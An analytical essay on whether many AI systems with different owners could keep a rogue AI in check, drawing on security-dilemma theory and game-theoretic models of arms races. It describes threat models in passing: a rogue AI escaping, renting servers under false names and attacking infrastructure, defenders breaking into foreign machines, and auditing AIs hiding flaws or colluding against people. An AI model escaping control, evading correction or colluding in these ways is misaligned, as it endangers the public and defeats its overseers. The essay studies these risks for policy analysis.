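# Does the security dilemma undermine the hope that many AI systems will keep each other in check?

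## Many AI systems, their owners and the security dilemma

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals no legitimate owner gave it and resists correction. Some people think that if many AI systems of comparable strength exist, and most of them do what their owners want, together they could stop any one that went rogue. This view, balance-of-power optimism, borrows from the study of international relations the idea that states keep each other in check. The main worry about it, which comes from the same field, is that an AI system strong enough to stop a rogue in another country looks like a weapon to that country's government. That government may then want one of its own, and the arms race that follows could undo the protection.

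Suppose a rogue AI escapes from the company that built it. It rents servers under false names and copies itself to data centres in four countries, where some of the copies begin to break into power and water systems. One of these countries, A, has an AI system that can find and delete the copies, and it clears A's machines within hours. Two of the others, both allies of A, switch off their infected data centres at A's request. The remaining copies are in the fourth country, B, which is A's main rival, and can spread back from there. A's system could shut those down too, but only by breaking into B's machines and taking control of them. Engineers in B who notice the intrusion would see a foreign state's AI moving through their data centres during a crisis, with only A's assurance about what it is looking for.

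The case is invented, but much of it has a counterpart in published work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contains a short story in which a rogue AI copies itself to many rentable servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people, after which the international community finds and deletes every copy. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that once such a system has entrenched itself around the world, removing it will take either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), an AI that runs only in data centres is technically fairly simple to shut down, while one that has spread to personal computers may be impossible to shut down. Because delay makes removal harder, A has a reason not to wait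 for B's permission.

### Rogue AI, defenders and reach

The International AI Safety Report of 2026 defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher adopts this definition and divides such events into adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, for instance when many systems interact faster than people can supervise them. A rogue AI is an adversarial case. An AI that attacks a power grid on a government's orders is dangerous but not rogue, because its owner can call it off.

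In this debate, an owner is the person, company or state whose wishes an AI system follows. A defender is a system that its owner uses to prevent, detect or stop rogue AI. Defenders can do this in two ways, which affect other owners very differently.

Hardening is protection that acts only on systems the owner controls, such as finding and fixing flaws in the owner's software or cutting an infected data centre off from the owner's network. Reach is the ability to act on systems the owner does not control, for example to disable a rogue AI abroad. In the case above, A's defender used hardening and similar measures at home but needed reach to deal with the copies in B.

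In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread from machine to machine, find a rogue AI and remove it. Such a tool would need advanced offensive cyber capabilities to establish itself on systems without their operators' permission. It would also have to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer doubts that a designer could secure both, since the restrictions that keep the hunter under control might also make it lose. The hunter would have one advantage, because it could use whole data centres of dedicated computing power while the rogue would have to use whatever it could find. Vermeer rates AI tools as more promising than the paper's other two options, shutting down the internet and destroying electronics with high-altitude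 nuclear explosions, but calls them highly speculative. The offensive capability matters most for relations between owners, because a hunter that can enter any machine to remove a rogue can also enter it for other purposes.

### Two levels: the AI systems and their owners

People often conflate two sets of relationships when they argue about a world of many AI systems. The first is among the systems and concerns which of them can detect, block or shut down which others. The second is among the owners, who decide what their systems may do and whose conflicts mostly predate AI.

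An "aligned" AI system here means one that does what its owner wants, though people often use the word to mean simply that a system is safe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests and not humanity's. They warn that a contest for power among such systems could threaten catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. The owners of AI companies think about national rivalry too. Rendall and colleagues quote an August 2026 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Two perfectly aligned systems can serve two governments that are preparing for war with each other, so the number of aligned systems in the world is a poor guide to how many of them would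 act together.

A policy that works at one level may also fail at the other. States have long used deterrence, the threat of punishment, against each other. It relies on an adversary that perceives the threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that an uncontrolled AI would be such an adversary, because sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. A government can therefore have a sound policy for deterring its rivals but no way to deter a rogue AI. A sound policy for stopping a rogue AI could also fail with rivals, if the tools it requires frighten them.

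An exercise RAND ran in 2025 shows officials caught between the levels. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through digital systems worldwide.

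The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war that called for an assertive response, including moves to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They saw the two responses as mutually exclusive. The sessions involved about fifty people, roughly a third of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. They played only the American side, so the result is evidence about how such people reason and not a forecast. Still, the players had to choose a response in the first turn, before they knew which kind of threat they faced. B's government would have the same problem as it watched A's defender move through B's data centres.

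Hardening avoids some of this trouble. Smith and colleagues report that players counted stronger cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications among the "no-regret" options, worth taking whoever the attacker was. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a superintelligent rogue would also stop an AI faithfully serving a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. It is far from certain that such defences can be built, and the paper's own title calls hardening difficult. Hardening also leaves open what to do about a rogue that has already established itself on someone else's machines.

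### Balance of power: equality and preponderance

According to balance-of-power theory, states protect their survival by preventing any one state from becoming strong enough to dominate the rest. A threatened state can balance against the threat, either by building up its own forces or by allying with others, or it can join the stronger side, which is called bandwagoning. States can balance against a would-be conqueror even if they dislike each other intensely, as long as they fear the conqueror more.

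Writers disagree about which distribution of power is safest. Under rough equality, no side can expect an easy victory. Some realist theorists, who explain world politics by the competition for power, think this keeps the peace because aggression is not worthwhile. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that peace is safest under preponderance, where one side is much stronger than the other, provided that the strong states are content with things as they are. He argued that an even distribution makes war more likely.

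The hope that AI systems will keep each other in check depends on their being roughly equal in strength, so that none could defeat all the others if it went rogue. The rogue's opponents must also be much stronger than it is, because an evenly matched rogue might win, or do enormous damage before it lost. Roughly equal systems have that advantage only if they combine against the rogue. Suppose one of ten equally strong systems goes rogue. If the other nine coordinate, the rogue has no hope of winning. If their owners keep them busy guarding against one another, the rogue can fight them one at a time.

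The comparison with states is also less exact here than the name suggests. A state decides whom it fears most and joins an alliance accordingly, but a defender acts on the decision of its owner, who may fear a rival government more than a rogue AI. Owners who balance against each other are behaving as the theory predicts, and this may keep their defenders from combining against a rogue AI.

### The security dilemma and what anarchy adds

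A security dilemma arises when steps one party takes to protect itself make others less secure, so that they arm too. John Herz, a German-born American scholar, coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz wrote that where groups live side by side "without being organized into a higher unity", each has to worry that others will attack or dominate it. Each acquires power to be safe, which makes its neighbours feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and a vicious circle begins even if nobody wants conquest.

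The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a very similar idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture published in 1950, he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, whereas historians writing long afterwards often find two sides that were each half right and a predicament that set them against each other. Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that for Herz, fear created a structure of conflict between groups, while for Butterfield, fear arose because one people could not understand how its own peaceful intentions could look threatening to another.

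They also disagreed about whether there was a remedy. Wheeler recounts in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008) that Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion. Herz thought two adversaries could come to see each other's hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own. In the case of A and B, the question is whether B could ever believe that A built its defender out of fear of rogue AI.

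Booth and Wheeler break the dilemma into two decisions. A government must first interpret what a rival is doing, without knowing the rival's motives for certain, and then choose a response. It can start a spiral of hostility that neither side wanted if it is wrongly suspicious, or leave itself open to coercion if it is too trusting. Vermeer's paper gives an extreme example of how an action could be misinterpreted. If the United States used high-altitude nuclear explosions to destroy the electronics on which a rogue AI depended, without prior communication and credible signals, this would look to other nuclear powers exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

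In international relations, anarchy is the absence of an authority above the parties that could protect them or enforce their agreements. Booth and Wheeler describe one tradition that accepts anarchy as a fact and holds that shared rules and institutions can dampen its effects. But anarchy still changes what a fearful party can safely do. If two companies in the same country distrust each other's defenders, either can turn to a regulator or a court, which can inspect the other's system and punish a break-in. Two states have no such authority to turn to. Each must also consider what the other may want in ten years, under another leader, when the defender will still be there. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen's harsh rule that states in this condition "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

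Some writers also apply the term "security dilemma" to humans and AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, the AI anticipates that humans may shut it down, and both have an incentive to strike first. This problem is separate from owners' fear of one another.

### The question and the four assumptions behind it

An owner arms when it gives its defender reach, and restrains when it does not. The question is whether fear among owners removes the protection that many defenders were supposed to give, which is narrower than whether an AI arms race would be bad. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make both war and the loss of control over AI more likely. Even if they are right on both counts, rogue systems could still be kept in check, because owners who arm against each other end up with many defenders that have reach.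 If all owners restrain, they avoid the race but may leave a rogue system safe in any country that cannot remove it by itself.

The disagreement between the optimists and their critics depends on four assumptions. One is about the offence-defence balance, which is whether attacking or protecting is easier and cheaper with a given technology. If protecting is much easier, hardening could provide most of the security and few owners would need reach. Another is about distinguishability, which is how far an outsider can tell a defensive capability or deployment from an offensive one. If B could see that A's defender was fit only for removing rogues, B would have less reason to answer it with a weapon. These are the two variables in the political scientist Robert Jervis's model of the security dilemma.

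Verification means checking, without relying on trust, that another party is doing what it says. It could help where distinguishability fails, because B might tolerate A's defender, even one capable of attack, if B could confirm how A was using it. The remaining assumption is about how many defenders there are and how many separate owners they have. Each additional defender could join the coalition against a rogue, but it also gives its owner's rivals another system to fear and could go rogue itself.

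## The argument that many AI systems would check a rogue one

Optimists usually make their case in a few sentences, often with the help of an analogy. In full, it has five premises:

1. Many AI systems of comparable strength exist, and they have different owners.
2. Most of them do what their owners want.
3. Every owner would lose if a rogue AI won.
4. Defenders can detect a rogue AI and stop it in time.
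5. Owners will use their defenders against it, either together or each on its own machines.

If all five are true, a rogue AI will face opponents that are together much stronger than it and that act before it grows too strong to stop.

Systems can be comparable in strength without being equal, and a rogue could be the strongest single system in the world and still lose to the rest. But the rest must be able to fail separately. If a billion people's personal AI agents all run on three companies' models, a hidden fault in one model could turn hundreds of millions of agents rogue at the same moment. The systems that follow their owners must also control most of the computing power, because a thousand loyal agents on phones may be no match for one rogue with a data centre.

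Even if every owner has an interest in stopping the rogue, owners act on what they believe. B's government will help stop the rogue only if it believes that the rogue will eventually threaten B too, and fears this more than it fears A. If the rogue has so far attacked only A's power grid, B might regard it as A's problem, or hope to learn something from the copies of it on B's own servers. The players in the RAND exercise wanted to cooperate with China only when they thought a rogue AI was behind the attack.

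To stop a rogue in time, defenders have to find its copies faster than it can make new ones, and someone has to be able to act wherever those copies are running. The easiest arrangement is for each owner to clear only its own machines, but this leaves the rogue safe wherever an owner cannot or will not act. Owners can close these gaps by acting together, but they then have to share what they know about the rogue and perhaps let each other's defenders onto their machines. Their common interest does not guarantee that they will, since each owner benefits from the rogue's defeat whether or not it helped.

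### Police, lawyers and a plural world

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument bluntly to TIME magazine in early 2024. The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, reprinted the exchange in *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*. He asked LeCun what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate built that goal into an AI. LeCun replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good systems would take the bad ones down, "the same way we have police or armies". Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun answered that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly.

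However, police officers in one country can join forces against a criminal without fearing one another, while countries often have armies because their neighbours do.

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on the risk of AI takeover, offered a more cautious version in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on the blog Cold Takes. He worries that AI systems could deceive the people who supervise them, and hopes that other AI systems could help by criticising their plans and auditing their behaviour. In one of his examples, a system with its own goals might notice a security flaw and keep quiet about it until the flaw was useful. A system that developers reward only for finding and fixing flaws has much less reason to hold back. It has even less reason if it competes with similar systems and must find flaws they missed to score even moderately well. A single developer could set up such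 checks among its own systems, so they do not depend on trust between rival owners.

Meta published a far more ambitious version in August 2026. In the essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg proposes giving every person a superintelligent agent, meaning one more capable than any human, and calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, courts would reach fairer decisions than they do now, when one side often has much more skill and money. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, these AIs would find and repair weaknesses everywhere, and the world's computers would be more secure than they are today.

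Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to AI that escapes human control. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents that pursue their owners' different goals and "check and compete with each other". As a further check, he wants several leading labs whose models have different values. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is one where a lab trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself, because no other system could then check it.

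Zuckerberg also argues that most systems will follow their owners. He reasons that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it works against their interests, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise such agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals. In his post, Karnofsky compares people who test an AI to King Lear, who had to judge how each of his daughters would behave once she had power over him from how she behaved before. Likewise, billions of satisfied users would be good evidence that agents behave well while people can still correct them, but much weaker evidence about what the same agents would do if they had a chance to escape correction.

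Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, starts from the danger of tyranny. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety depends on one extremely powerful AI that trustworthy people have built well, with a "Plural" world, where almost everyone has access to powerful AI and safety comes from decentralisation and mutual checks. Naam concedes that the plural world will have accidents and malicious use. But he argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict access.

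In an interview he republished in November as *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam adds an economic reason to expect many comparable systems. Customers can switch between language models very easily, so no company can lock them in as the makers of operating systems could. Naam would like developers "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

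Much depends on what one model could do "by itself", meaning how much damage it could cause if the others responded late or not at all. An optimist cannot assume that other systems would oppose a rogue, because that is the conclusion the argument is supposed to establish. Naam's appeal to history also has less force against the security dilemma than against fears of runaway AI, because arms races between states are at least as well documented as the abuses of concentrated power.

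### Balance at home and a lead abroad

In his essay, Zuckerberg calls for three distributions of power at once. He writes that individuals should have broadly equal access to superintelligence, that the defenders who protect society from bad actors "must always have a greater balance of power and resources", and that America and its allies should lead their geopolitical rivals.

Within one country, equality among citizens can coexist with a stronger police force. Zuckerberg expects law enforcement and the military to run the same models as everyone else with more computing power, and in some cases to have better models. This is preponderance, the arrangement Organski thought safest among states. Citizens can accept it as long as laws and courts control the people who hold the power. Zuckerberg recognizes the danger and wants agents to have a private mode that even Meta could not see into.

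No court controls the stronger of two rival states. The essay proposes that leading labs give the US government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before public release. It supports export controls to slow foreign labs and suggests the government may need "some period of advantage in using advanced systems". An American official could regard all of this as precaution, but an official in a rival country would see a foreign government with early access to the best tools for finding software flaws, including flaws in programs the rival uses.

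Zuckerberg could reply that he has only a short lead in mind. He writes that competitors copy innovations within months, and Meta plans to distribute its models around the world and make some of them open source. A rival a few months behind still has systems of comparable strength, which is all the first premise requires. But he also warns that America may lose its lead if it delays releases by even a month, which would be worse for the world. If he is right, a month could matter as much to America's rivals.

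Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises this pattern of thought in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He finds it in what he calls a jingoistic post by an American technology entrepreneur, and in a plan defended by the blogger Scott Alexander. Under the plan, safety-minded companies would race ahead, use their lead to make one AI safe, and release it just before less careful companies caught up. Buterin thinks both amount to the belief that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should build it first. He suggests that in the average conflict each side may have equally valid grounds for thinking itself right.

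Zuckerberg would reject the part of Alexander's plan in which a lab holds its model back, but his case for an American lead has the same form, and a Chinese official could use it to argue for a Chinese lead. A rogue system would be beatable because many other systems would be about as strong, but owners who believe they are safe only when they are ahead will keep trying to end that balance.

### Hardening and the need for reach

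The lawyers in Zuckerberg's thought experiment argue before a judge whose ruling both sides must obey, so the example leaves out anarchy. The cybersecurity example works without a judge because its AIs harden systems against any attacker. Most of the examples that other optimists give also involve hardening. Naam speaks of giving defenders the tools "to make their own sites more secure", and Karnofsky's flaw-finding systems repair the flaws they find. LeCun is the exception, since his good AIs go after the bad ones.

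Hardening computers against attack would help a lot, because a rogue AI that cannot break into them has fewer places to run and less to threaten people with. Zuckerberg thinks the matter will be settled once superintelligence makes most of the world's code verifiably secure. He points out that companies have already used openly available models to repair flaws after security incidents, such as the one at the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

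But a rogue does not always have to break in. In the case of A and B, it rented servers under false names, so no software repair would have kept it out. It could also run on machines whose owners never install the repairs. If the owner of the machines cannot or will not remove it, someone else needs reach into those machines to do so.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that powerful, well-behaved AI systems would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from out-of-control ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust even a good AI enough, and defenders may lack the necessary resources. It may also be necessary to prevent a dangerous AI from ever existing. Byrnes thought it unlikely that better cybersecurity, global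 coordination or more resilient societies would solve these problems.

The measures Byrnes thought might be adequate were all extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, entrusting the defence to friendly AI that does not submit to human correction, or building an enormous defence system after a catastrophe. He did not expect people to take any of them, partly because responsible actors would be reluctant to use AI aggressively and partly because a mistake could be disastrous.

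This casts doubt on the premise that defenders can stop a rogue in time. Owners careful enough to keep their AI under control will probably also hesitate to send it into other people's computers, while nobody restrains the rogue. Byrnes's case rests on argument rather than experiment, and his pessimism about cybersecurity dates from before AI systems could find and repair security flaws on a large scale. Better technology would do less to resolve his doubts about whether owners would act.

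Owners also have a legal reason to hesitate. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that if an AI follows its owner's wishes, the owner must obey the law and is liable for breaking it. In practice, such an AI could not operate outside the law either, so LeCun's good AI may have no right to stop the bad one. A government could change its own law to let its defenders act abroad. That would solve A's legal problem, but it would not make B feel any safer.

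*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers an owner who goes further and uses the first AGI to stop others from building their own. Unless that AI had almost magical abilities, it would have to break into other projects' software to sabotage them, then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. Stopping these projects would also be harder politically than stopping a rogue AI that nobody wants, because their owners may want to keep them. But the means of stopping either are much the same. As the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2024) notes in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an AI general enough to thwart an attack could also be used for offence.

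### The reply that defence could do without reach

The best optimistic reply to Byrnes is that hardening may become so good that owners rarely need reach. David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a £59 million British programme on AI safety, describes how this might happen in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He expects some AI systems to go rogue, but he also expects many aligned ones and wants them to form a coalition.

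In Dalrymple's account, companies would instruct their AI agents to join the coalition because members could deal honestly with one another and the companies would profit from the trade. The agents would spend part of their time on public goods, mainly formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a precise specification. Dalrymple has in mind the operating systems of phones and computers, and the barriers that keep one browser tab from interfering with another. The coalition's members would run on several companies' models, so that a single bad decision in training could not corrupt most of them.

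The defensive work in this plan does not require an AI to enter anyone's machine without permission. B could install a verified operating system that A's companies had written, and could in principle check the proof itself. B would have no similar way to benefit from a program that A used to break into foreign data centres.

Buterin extends the idea to the physical world in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a widely read scenario about AI takeover. He argues that if the most powerful AI could cover the countryside with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second most powerful could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by the same date. He also imagines an automatic system that would detect a new pathogen and tell people how to adjust their immune systems against it. The argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes that only the attacker's technology will advance.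 But it does not show that governments and landlords would order the work before the danger was obvious, and Buterin himself complains that much of government in 2025 still ran on pen and paper.

Dalrymple admits that his plan has weaknesses. He says that the present balance between offence and defence "is not great" and that it will probably take another year or two before the coalition exists and can defend people. In the meantime he expects cyberattacks to do much more damage. When the host asked how the coalition would get started, he called this "a bit of a gap in my strategy" and guessed that it would happen by chance as many people tried many things. He puts the probability of catastrophe at less than five per cent, but he bases this partly on his own long conversations with AI models, and he says he cannot transfer that evidence to anybody else.

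Verified software could stop a rogue AI from breaking into new machines, but it would not remove one from servers it had rented. The coalition would still depend on the owner of those servers to remove it, and that owner might be B.

### Collusion and runaway leads

The AI systems that optimists expect to oppose a rogue might instead side with each other against people. Karnofsky raises the possibility that, under his own proposal, an auditing system with hidden aims might best serve those aims by not reporting the most important problems it finds in other systems. To reduce this risk, he proposes using systems that differ enough to make coordination difficult, including some that are deliberately less capable.

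*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how groups of AI agents that broke loose at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This is strong evidence that agents can cooperate in ways their owner does not want, but weaker evidence that agents from rival companies, with different training, would do the same.

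Dalrymple thinks rogue AIs would find it hard to agree with each other, and that aligned systems would find it easier, because "every good AI is good in the same way" while "every rogue AI is rogue in its own way". He may be right about their goals, but systems with different goals can still make deals, as states with little in common have often done against a shared enemy.

One system might also pull so far ahead that the rest could not stop it even if they all tried. Zuckerberg himself describes this danger. He writes that once AI can improve itself, a system might find ways to get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt of power. It could then have more effective computing power than everyone else combined while running on a small part of the world's hardware.

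If a system uses a share *s* of the world's computing power a hundred times as efficiently as everyone else uses the rest, it overtakes them combined when 100*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, which is when *s* is above 1/101, or just under one per cent.

Zuckerberg offers two ways to preserve the balance. Several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time, though he doubts that anyone could count on the resulting systems to be benevolent. He prefers that Meta and others build so much computing capacity that they can spend enough of it on self-improvement to stay competitive while most of it still serves people's own goals. This is not enough by itself, because if nine-tenths of the world's computing power served people and one-tenth ran a system a hundred times as efficient, that system would still be about eleven times as strong as everything else. The plan works only if the improvements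 reach people's agents before the gap becomes decisive. Naam's point about competition gives some reason to expect this, since rival companies copy each other, but it describes companies that sell their models, and a company might keep a self-improving system to itself.

### Why the security dilemma is a separate objection

Answering both objections completely would still leave the security dilemma. Suppose that every defender follows its owner's wishes perfectly, never colludes with another AI, and cannot pull ahead of the others. Suppose also that hardening works well but leaves some rogues that only a defender with reach could remove. The owners would still have to judge whether each other's defenders are a threat.

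In *On Democratizing ASI [artificial superintelligence] to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Michael Dickens (2026) counts dangers like these among what he calls post-alignment risks, catastrophic risks that remain even if developers solve alignment. He takes seriously the hope that people could protect their interests if everyone had a personal AI, but he warns that the spread of AI also increases catastrophic risks from competition. Dalrymple, though optimistic, includes two such dangers in the risk he thinks remains: a clash between two strong, violent coalitions, and a first strike by a state with an unproven weapon.

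The remedies for the security dilemma also differ from those for collusion or a runaway lead. Developers can make collusion harder by training their systems differently, and they can prevent a runaway lead by sharing improvements, but neither step helps one owner learn what another intends. If different training means more separate owners, it may even give more parties reason to fear each other.

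The security dilemma mainly affects the premise that owners will use their defenders against the rogue, together or in parallel. It also affects whether defenders can stop a rogue in time, because an owner who expects to alarm a rival may not give its defender the reach it needs until it is too late. Better alignment does not remove the difficulty. If A's defender were perfectly obedient, B would not have to worry about accidents, but the defender would limit itself to removing the rogue's copies only for as long as A's government wanted that. It would attack B's power stations if A's government decided to do so.

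## How fear can start an arms race among owners who want only defence

B's government cannot be sure what A's government will do with its defender. That uncertainty can be enough to start an arms race even if both governments want only to be safe, as the American political scientist Robert Jervis showed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

Jervis compares the safety of citizens with that of states. Householders can bar their windows or move to a safer district without threatening anyone but burglars. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Countries with coasts and colonies had to worry about it whatever Britain intended. Hardening an AI system is like barring the windows, but extending its reach is like building the navy, because it gives other owners reason to worry even if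 its owner wants only defence.

### The spiral

Suppose country A's government fears rogue AI and does not want to attack country B. After an outbreak of rogue AI, it gives its defensive AI access to computers abroad so that the defender can delete copies there. Officials in B cannot see A's motives, and the same access could be used for an attack. If they trust A wrongly, they could lose control of their own infrastructure, while suspecting A wrongly seems to mean only some needless precautions, so they plan as if A intends to attack.

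B's precaution is a defender with reach of its own. To be able to hit back quickly, B has it hide access points in A's networks, and A's engineers find some of them. A's officials know that they built their own defender for use against rogues, and they assume that B knows this too. They therefore see no innocent reason for the intrusion and conclude that B was dangerous all along. When A extends its defender's reach, B's officials take this as proof that they were right to be afraid of A.

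Jervis, like Butterfield, blames such spirals partly on leaders who do not see that their own arms frighten others, and so do not see that others may arm out of fear. In 1949, at a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. He applied a biblical saying to anyone who complained: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." An official in A might say the same of a government that objected to a defender against rogue AI.

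Leaders who reason like Acheson also tend to buy too many arms, because they think money is the only cost. The area a state tries to protect can also keep growing. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every few years the general staff found a new region to guard in order to protect the gateways of India, and that "those gateways are getting further and further away from India". A's reach could grow in the same way if it had to watch more and more foreign networks to protect the access it already had.

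It would help if leaders understood all this, but it might not be enough. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (2011) calls the security dilemma the "rational foundation" of Jervis's spiral. A small example shows how two owners could both arm even if they understood their situation perfectly.

### Two owners who can each restrain or arm

The first number in each cell of the table is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

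| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The best outcome for both owners is that neither arms. They then rely on hardening their own systems, help each other against rogues and need not fear each other's defenders. If only one arms, it is safe from the other, but it has spent resources on arming and frightened the other owner. The owner that held back is exposed, which is the worst outcome. If both arm, neither is helpless, but both have spent the resources and both risk a clash.

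Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain. A's expected results are:

- if A restrains: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- if A arms: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is at least as good as arming for A when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least 2/3. A loses two points by restraining if B arms (0 instead of 2), but only one point by arming if B restrains (3 instead of 4). A must therefore think B at least twice as likely to restrain as to arm.

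Even if A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will restrain, it expects a payoff of 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from arming, so it arms. If B thinks the same about A, both end up with 2, although each would have preferred mutual restraint and thought the other would probably restrain. According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited (the 0 in the table) drives the security dilemma more than anything else. How bad being exploited is depends partly on the offence-defence balance.

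Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and they would all rather eat stag than rabbit. But if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts the others may therefore chase a rabbit first, and voicing that doubt gives the others more reason to do the same.

Officials do think this way, and they can leave out the best option. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building. The memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

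A stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when arming alone is worth more than mutual restraint. Suppose arming alone were worth 5 instead of 3, because the armed owner could make the other do as it wished. Arming would then bring 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every value of *p*, so A would arm even if it were certain that B would restrain. The confidence that lets owners restrain in a stag hunt would only assure each that it could safely exploit the other. Jervis adds that repetition reduces the difference between the two games, since an owner that expects to deal with the other indefinitely may give up a quick gain to keep the cooperation going.

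Rogue AI could turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma even if neither owner wants to dominate the other. If hardening is weak and rogues often hide in other countries, A may value the ability to remove them so highly that it prefers arming alone to mutual restraint. A would then want that ability even if B proved itself harmless. The example is a stag hunt only if owners who show restraint can deal with most rogues by other means.

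### How a small doubt can spread

In the example, a small doubt does no harm, because an owner who is 99 per cent sure that the other will hold back will do the same. But small doubts can make an arms race certain if owners differ in ways that their rivals cannot see. The economists Baliga and Sjöström proved this in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), using a model in which two players decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon.

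Each player knows how reluctant it is to build weapons, but not how reluctant the other is. This reluctance can have any source, including moral scruples and other uses for the money. A player with very little reluctance will build no matter what the other does. Any other player would prefer that neither built, but would build if it were sure the other would.

Suppose each player's cost of building a weapon is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A player loses 12 if only the other has the weapon and gains 0.1 if only they have it. Only players with a cost below 0.1, one in a hundred, would build whatever the other does. But that creates a 1 per cent risk of losing 12, which is worth 0.12 to avoid. Together with the small gain from being the only one armed, this makes building worthwhile for everyone with a cost up to about 0.22. The risk of facing an armed rival is now 2.2 per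 cent, so players with a cost up to 0.36 build as well. After ten rounds of this reasoning, 30 per cent of players would build, and after seventeen, all of them would.

Baliga and Sjöström show that an arms race is the only equilibrium whenever *F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every cost *c*. Here *F*(*c*) is the probability that a player's cost is *c* or less, and *d* is the loss from being the only one unarmed. In the example the left side is 1.2*c*, so the condition holds. It fails if few players have low costs. If nearly all costs lay between 8 and 10, the reasoning would stop almost at once, because a one per cent risk of losing 12 would not justify a cost of 8 or more. It would also stop if everybody knew one player's true preferences.

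Nobody in a defence ministry works through seventeen rounds of this reasoning, and officials who stopped after three would mostly hold back. The proof describes an extreme case, but it shows why the number of owners who could arm easily matters for AI. A fleet takes a state years to build, whereas an owner whose capable AI system already finds flaws in the owner's software may need to change little more than its permissions to give it some ability to act against other owners' systems. If so, many owners can arm easily, and the doubt can spread easily from one to the next.

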